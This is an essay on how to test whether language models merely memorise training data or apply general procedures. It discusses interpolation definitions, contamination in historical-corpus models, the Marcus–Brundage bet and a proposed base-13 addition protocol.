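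A failure is also evidence, but weaker evidence than a success. It has a probability of 0.9 on the sceptic's hypothesis and 0.4 on the rival's, so it favours the sceptic by 2.25 to 1, and it would take seven failures to outweigh the three successes. These figures hold only if the problems are independent. If all three depend on the same trick, so that a model that solves one will solve the others, the three successes together favour the rival by only 6 to 1, the same as a single success.

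A sceptic who loses at 216 to 1 can move the 10% to a harder kind of problem and start again with a hypothesis that hasn't yet lost. We can keep track of the losses by assigning probabilities from the start to every possible limit, and to there being none. With ten levels of difficulty, for example, a limit at level 6 means that a model passes the first five levels and none after that. We could give a probability of 0.5 to there being no limit within the ten levels, and 0.05 to a limit at each level. When a model passes a level, we rule out a limit at that level and divide each remaining probability by their sum.

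| Levels passed | Limit at the next level | Limit at any remaining level | No limit within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.412 | 0.588 |
| 7 | 0.077 | 0.231 | 0.769 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

After seven successes, the remaining probabilities are 0.5 for no limit and 0.05 for a limit at each of the three remaining levels, for a total of 0.65. The probability of a limit is now 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077, at the next level and 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, across all three. The seven successes have made a limit less likely but haven't ruled it out.

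The two middle columns move in opposite directions. Each success makes a limit somewhere less likely but a limit at the very next level slightly more likely, because fewer levels remain where it could be. So a sceptic who has been wrong seven times still has reason to watch the eighth level closely. But the probability of failure at the next level never reaches 10%, which falls far short of justifying a confident forecast of failure each time.

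These results depend heavily on how the sceptic spread the probability at the start. Someone who spreads the same 0.5 evenly over 1,000 levels will still think a limit 49.8% likely after seven successes. Someone who puts 0.25 on the first level, 0.125 on the second, and keeps halving it for each level after that will think a limit less than 1% likely. Sceptics who expected early failure should have changed their minds a great deal. Those who thought the limit might be anywhere have little reason to change theirs, but they also had no grounds for predicting failure at any particular task.

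The calculation also assumes that the model didn't pass because the answers had leaked. Suppose there was an even chance that the answers to every level had leaked, so that the model would pass whether or not it had a limit. After seven successes, the probability of a limit somewhere in the ten levels would then be 39% instead of 23%. Real tasks don't have a clear order of difficulty either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi but not a river crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution, and it isn't obvious which of the two belongs on the higher level.

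### Similar to what?

People can move the boundary so freely because "similar to the training data" has no agreed meaning. The companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check how close a question is to anything in it. Even with the data, they would have to decide what kind of similarity to measure. A multiplication of two ten-digit numbers is far from every training example if similarity means having the same digits, but very close to many if it means using the same method. The unit distance proof uses number systems similar to those in earlier work on error-correcting codes, but its subject is completely different.

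One definition of interpolation looks more objective. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) treats each example as a point and counts a new case as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training examples. For dots on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

When each example consists of many numbers, almost every new example falls outside the convex hull of the training examples. With 1,000 training examples, a new one has about a 0.2% chance of being the highest or lowest on any one measurement. With 1,000 independent measurements, the chance that it stays within the training range on all of them is only about 14%. Even then it may lie outside the hull, which doesn't fill the corners of that range. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, new points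 start to fall inside the hull reliably only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples. That is around 10^13 for 100 dimensions and more than 10^147 for 1,000.

Balestriero and colleagues checked this on photographs. One of their networks describes each photograph with 512 numbers. When they used ten of these numbers, 90% of new photographs from a large collection lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

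On this definition, the claim that models only interpolate is false. But it is also false of a program that copies the label of the closest training picture, so this result doesn't count in favor of language models. Balestriero and colleagues reasonably conclude that whether an input is inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) used two of the same picture collections and reached the opposite conclusion. Its networks ended in a layer of 128 numbers, but eight or even four numbers were enough to reproduce their decisions. In this smaller space, most of the new pictures lay inside the hull. Similarly, a village halfway along a curved road between two towns is between them by road, even though it isn't on the straight line that joins them on the map.

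Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance from the nearest training examples predicted errors better than the hull did, which suggests a more useful way to measure similarity. For text, though, researchers would still have to define distance. Unless they do so before seeing the results, sceptics and optimists can each choose a definition that supports their own view.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

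Reizinger and colleagues explain why a model's limits can't be worked out from how well it predicts ordinary text. A model's score is an average over the text it meets, so text that never occurs has no effect on the score. In their experiment with strings of a's followed by b's, nothing in training settled what should come after "abaa". Two models could agree on every string that does occur and still continue "abaa" in completely different ways.

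Most strange prompts can occur in real text, but so rarely that average scores barely reflect how a model handles them. Suppose that two models differ only on one token in a billion, where one gives the right token a probability close to 1 and the other gives it 1 in 1,000. The weaker model's loss is about ten bits higher on each of those tokens, but only a hundred-millionth of a bit higher per token on average, which is far too little for any ordinary test to detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about learning from examples in a prompt. For the kind of artificial text they consider, a model can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score and still give the wrong answer to long prompts made up of such examples.

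This is close to Goodman's riddle, with training text in place of emeralds. The same text is consistent with a model that does well on unfamiliar inputs and with one that fails on them. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. So knowing that a model was trained only to predict text, or that it does this extremely well, isn't enough to conclude whether it will fail or succeed beyond its corpus.

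### "A bigger model will fix it"

Optimists have a hypothesis with the same fault. When a model fails, they can say that a bigger model would have succeeded, or the same model with a better prompt. No failure can refute this, since there is always a bigger model to build and another prompt to try.

There is a good argument for the part about prompts. Gwern Branwen (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If a model translates a page of Finnish correctly, it must have some knowledge of Finnish, but a model that replies with nonsense may just have misread the request. Most of the time when GPT-3 "failed" him, Branwen eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. GPT-4's results on the base-9 sums support his point, since it did far better with worked examples in its prompt.

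As a rule for settling disputes, however, it would mean that nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Branwen was writing about proof, and a failure can be evidence without being proof. In the example with 10% and 60%, each failure favoured the sceptic by 2.25 to 1, and repeated failures strengthen that evidence. Trying many prompts also makes a lucky success more likely. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to a question, someone who tries 50 prompts has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A prompt found this way is evidence of the ability only if it also works on other questions.

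"Scale" is as vague as "similar". It can mean more parameters, more text, more computation during training or more computation for each answer. On ARC-AGI-1, years of bigger models had brought little progress before o3 solved most of the puzzles. Few people on either side had specified what they meant by scale, so both sides could count the result as a win. Those who had said that scale would be enough could point to the enormous amount of computation o3 used per puzzle, and those who had said it wouldn't could point to its new kind of training.

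The GPT-3-era forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* fairly points out that the optimists' usual argument for expecting a large gain in intelligence from the next increase in size rests entirely on the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But the post's own forecast is partly hard to test. It predicts that larger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not, though it will get easier to make them produce text that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning. Even a correct proof of a new theorem could be dismissed as text of that kind. The post also makes a testable prediction, that little will come of this ability, and the mathematics of 2026 has refuted it, at least for models that have also had later training.

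Both camps can also appeal to the distinction between performance, which is how a system does on a test, and competence, which is its underlying ability. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence that further facts can overturn in either direction. A sceptic can therefore say that a model succeeded without having the ability, and an optimist can say that a model had the ability but something kept it from succeeding. Either may be right, but each needs to say what caused the mismatch and check it. When reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, their defenders blamed the limit on how much the models could write. This was a proper explanation because people could check it, and it turned out to account for only part of the failure.

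### Memorisation as the default assumption

Some sceptics would say they have no duty to make predictions, because memorisation is the null hypothesis, which researchers should assume until the evidence rules it out. Millière and Buckner recommend starting from this assumption, though they think the evidence does rule out a pure lookup table. They compare this approach to Morgan's Canon, the principle in animal psychology that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process if a simpler one explains its behaviour.

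Animal psychologists have good reason to be strict. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was watching his questioners, who relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. If so, Hans should fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he did. People can fool themselves about language models in many more ways, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before crediting a model with a general procedure.

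Pfungst's explanation was dull but precise enough to be refuted. If Hans had answered correctly when nobody present knew the answer, Pfungst would have had to give it up. A null hypothesis works only if it assigns probabilities to the possible results. "The model recalls stored answers" does this when the questions are new, but "the model is doing some kind of retrieval" doesn't, so no result could reject it. Failing to reject a null hypothesis also doesn't confirm it, since a test as small as 17 questions will miss most real differences. Guerzhoy accepts that formalising sceptical arguments loses some nuance, but sees an advantage in this because a theory with too much nuance can become too flexible to refute.

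### What if developers train on the failures?

Sceptics can also reply that developers may be the ones moving the boundary. Critics publish a list of mistakes, developers add those cases to the training data, and the next model gets them right. If this happens, the claim that models fail beyond what they have memorised would be true of both the old model and the new one, which has memorised more cases.

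Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the event it predicts. The name refers to the oracle whose prophecy set off the events that fulfilled it. Here the effect works in reverse, because publishing an example of failure helps the next model succeed on it. A sceptic's list of refuted examples can therefore make the sceptic look worse than they deserve. Outsiders usually can't tell how often this happens, because developers seldom publish their training data.

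The reply is worth taking seriously partly because it can be tested. If developers are patching individual mistakes, new models should improve much more on the published prompts than on unpublished ones of the same kind. If a model gets 45% of both right, and its successor gets 95% of the published prompts but only 55% of the unpublished ones, then about 40 points of the 50-point gain on the published prompts came from patching. If the successor gets 93% of the unpublished prompts right, almost none of the gain did. Developers may instead train on thousands of similar problems, which would raise scores on both sets. But the model would then have learned a skill that carries over to new examples, and even a narrow skill of that kind isn't memorisation in the sense the sceptic's argument requires.

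Developers could plausibly have patched models' answers to the 157 prompts that Marcus and Davis published, because a small team could deal with a list that long in an afternoon. They could not have patched in the products of randomly chosen ten-digit numbers, because there are too many to list. They also could not have patched in a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because no one knew of one.

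## What test could decide between memorisation and a general procedure?

Sceptics and optimists could agree on a test and still disagree about what the result meant. To prevent that, a sceptic first has to say where the model will fail, in terms that someone else can measure, such as the number of digits in a sum. The two sides then have to predict different results beyond that point, because a score of 60% can't decide between them if both expected about 60%.

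The questions also have to be new, and someone has to be able to search the training corpus or at least know its cutoff date. People should take the same test for comparison. Each side should write down which result would change its mind, and about what. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tests models in invented physical worlds, does some of this. It fixed the plans for its main tests in advance and published the prompts, the models' answers and the judges' verdicts, so anyone can check whether the pass mark changed.

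### Stopping the clock in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI system can make a scientific discovery using only knowledge from before that discovery. In a TIME profile (2025), he suggested asking whether a system could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that, at a summit in New Delhi that February, he described training a system on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at the theory, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis means this as a test for human-level AI, which he now expects within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

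One of his own researchers, Zahavy (2026), has predicted that language models will fail. *LLMs can't jump* argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the leap from experience to new axioms, though Zahavy grants that a model could plausibly work out the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions. His prediction is risky in Popper's sense, but a cutoff of 1906 would test it better than 1911. Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907, so a corpus that ends in 1911 could already contain the assumption that Zahavy thinks a model can't reach.

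Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Disguising the problem doesn't always work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival theories was the true reinterpretation of the evidence. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the historical episodes named and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, with everything renamed. The exception was Einstein's special relativity, which the model got right every time because its algebra is recognisable under any names. The study used only five episodes, but it suggests that relativity is a particularly poor subject for a disguised test.

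### Models that have read only old books

A few researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on historical text. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on the results. The model mostly failed, writing plausible physics in the style of its sources. But when given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, a large hint that would have partly explained any success.

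The largest such model described so far is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested whether models trained on this text could write programs in Python, a language created decades later. Each model was given a few example programs and 100 tries at each problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

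Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the function is short and has few places where a single change makes sense, so a model that edited it more or less at random could hit on the minus sign within 100 tries. A count of how often Talkie chose that edit, compared with the useless ones, would be much better evidence than one success.

### How later text gets in

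A single page about relativity in the corpus would invalidate Hassabis's test, and modern text gets into old collections easily. An earlier version of Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say the likely sources are modern documents with the wrong date and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Software that transcribes scanned pages can also introduce modern text, because the most accurate systems are AI models that sometimes insert modern facts. Hla's project had a similar problem. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the model was trained on some text from after 1900.

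In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their corpus heavily but still found that their model, TypewriterLM, contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library catalogues, which can date a journal volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s was dated before 1913.

Turning such a model into a chatbot creates another leak of modern information, because developers usually train it on answers that a modern model wrote or rated. To limit this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made up of words from the relevant historical passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

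Models were tested for leakage with questions about historical events from before and after their cutoffs. By the looser of two marking schemes, one version of TypewriterLM could describe 0.6% of the later events. That figure may understate the leakage, because the model could describe only 20.3% of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events about as well as the earlier ones, its corpus may cover around 3% of events after 1913.

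Another check is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each year, which should drop sharply at the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, found that the probability fell gradually and started falling before 1840, partly because the main court chronicles in the corpus stop in 1820. It also fell for models whose training text didn't end in 1840. A fall like this therefore can't prove that a corpus contains no text from after its cutoff.

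### Why a failure would settle little

A model that derived general relativity from an uncontaminated corpus would refute Zahavy and nearly every retrieval explanation. A failure would show much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, and today's historical models are bad at most things. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. They also estimate that there is only enough old text to train a model like the original ChatGPT, which was far weaker than the models that disproved conjectures in 2026.

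Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin scored higher on standard tests, but its advantage on knowledge questions shrank by about half once they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. If neither Talkie nor the twin can derive an unfamiliar theory, the cause is probably the size of the models rather than the text missing from Talkie's training data.

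*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws instead. These seem more useful than the 1911 test for studying memorisation, because nobody has written down the answers, researchers can choose how hard the laws are, and people who have never seen these worlds can take the same test.

### Finding the nearest training example

When a corpus is public, researchers can look for whatever a model might have copied. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training text runs to trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out the steps:

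1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
2. Starting at each word in turn, find the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word anywhere in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break off inside a word.
4. Drop any run that lies inside a longer one.

The search uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, the search can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to check, which takes only about 42 steps for four trillion positions.

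In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "performing at a young age and gained". That phrase could appear in almost any singer's biography, so the match doesn't show where the model learned about Dion.

The tool can also miss a source that the model did use. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but in passages of more than 15 tokens the new names broke the text into short fragments that many programs share, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first. It would have the same trouble with a translation, a paraphrase, or a solved problem with different numbers.

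Comparing meanings instead of words finds more reworded test questions in training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used this method on part of Olmo 3's training data, then trained a model further on such duplicates. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over several steps, scores rose by about 20 percentage points, both on the questions whose duplicates were used in training and on the rest of the test. Training on text that was only about similar things did not raise scores.

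Stored answers can't explain the gain on questions that the model hadn't seen in any form. But the model may have learned only how questions on that test work. Researchers should therefore search the training data for anything from the same test, as well as for the question itself. They could then plot accuracy against each question's distance from the nearest training example. A steep fall would favour retrieval and a flat line would favour a general procedure, provided that the researchers chose the distance measure before seeing the results.

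### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Opponents can also settle on a test in public. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, published the terms of a bet on 30 December 2024. According to Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
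- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
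- Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the result. Each task is allowed about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The system can be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be ten completely separate systems.

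The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. At those odds, Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident he is, and the announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from it. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

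The bet was still open in December 2026, with 13 months to run. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture to the discovery task. But whether that disproof is paradigm-shifting, or a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, depends largely on the judges.

As a forecast, the bet is clear about who concedes what, but it is a poor test of memorisation because the two men were betting on human-level AI in general. Marcus would win if AI did seven of the tasks but failed at those involving novels, films and screenplays, even if no form of retrieval could explain its success at the seven.

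The proof task shows how opponents can improve a test before anyone knows the result. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, Marcus's collaborator, who had framed the task. The amended version requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may rely only on results that are already in computer-checked libraries or can be connected to them with a limited amount of extra reading.

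### A protocol for adding in base 13

Suppose a sceptic and an optimist want to know how an open model adds. They choose base 13, which hardly anyone uses, and write A, B and C for ten, eleven and twelve. In base 13, 47 + 38 is 82, because 7 and 8 make one thirteen and two, so the 2 is written down and the 1 is carried. The model gets a page of rules and may write out its working, but it has no calculator.

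The two first search the corpus together. Suppose they find no addition, in any base, of numbers longer than 60 digits. The sceptic names 60 digits as the boundary, and they agree to test the model on 200 random sums of 30-digit numbers and 200 of 120-digit numbers. A computer will draw these sums only after both have signed the protocol. They also include short sums and some special cases.

The optimist's prediction depends on the model's score at 30 digits, because adding two 120-digit numbers correctly is like getting four 30-digit sums right in a row. If the model scores 97% at 30 digits, a procedure that is equally reliable in every column should score 0.97^4, or about 89%, at 120. The sceptic predicts less than 20%. Chance would move a score on 200 sums by only two or three points, so the two predictions are easy to tell apart. If the model scored only 20% at 30 digits, both would predict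 a score near zero at 120, and they would have to start with shorter sums.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | No random 30-digit sum comes out right. | More than a few right answers |
| N-gram statistics (last five tokens) | Changing a digit early in the first number leaves the answer the same. | The answer changes by the right amount |
| Nearest match | 47 + 38 gives 85, as in the many base-10 examples. | 82, and right answers to most sums of this kind |
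| Shallow heuristic (a carry moves only one column) | 6666 + 6667 gives CC00. | 10000, and equal accuracy with and without long chains of carries |
| Interpolation (by number of digits) | Under 20% at 120 digits | Over 70% at 120 digits |
| General procedure | About 89% at 120 digits | Under 20% at 120 digits |

The shortcut in the fourth row is to decide whether to carry by looking only at the two digits to the right. It would get most two-digit sums right, so the protocol needs special cases. Other shortcuts are possible, and the sceptic has to name them before the test.

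Before the model sees any questions, a group of adults learns base 13 from the same page and does sums of both lengths with pencil, paper and plenty of time. If their accuracy at 120 digits falls below the 70% pass mark, the mark is too strict and the two sides lower it.

They also agree that if the model scores above 70%, the sceptic will accept that it has a method of adding that works well beyond its examples, and if it scores below 20%, the optimist will accept that it doesn't. Between those scores, neither concedes, and they check which columns the model got wrong. They can also change a carry in the model's written working and let the model continue. If the next digit doesn't change, the working does not produce the answer.

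A model that succeeds on 120-digit sums because the method is the same as for short ones is using the method, so a sceptic couldn't explain away its success by pointing to that similarity. The result would still apply only to addition in this model. Outsiders could give the same sums to the strongest models, but they couldn't check the boundary without seeing the corpora.

### Claims that no test can reach

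No score on these sums would count for or against the constitutive claims, such as the one about accountability, or claims of interpolation that lack a stated measure of similarity. However, the company that owns a secret corpus could check the claim that an answer was somewhere in it, even if nobody else can.

The optimist's hypothesis is also partly untestable. A general procedure for addition works for numbers of any length, but no finite set of sums can show that a model would never fail. The same is true of people who can add, since nobody has tested them on million-digit numbers.
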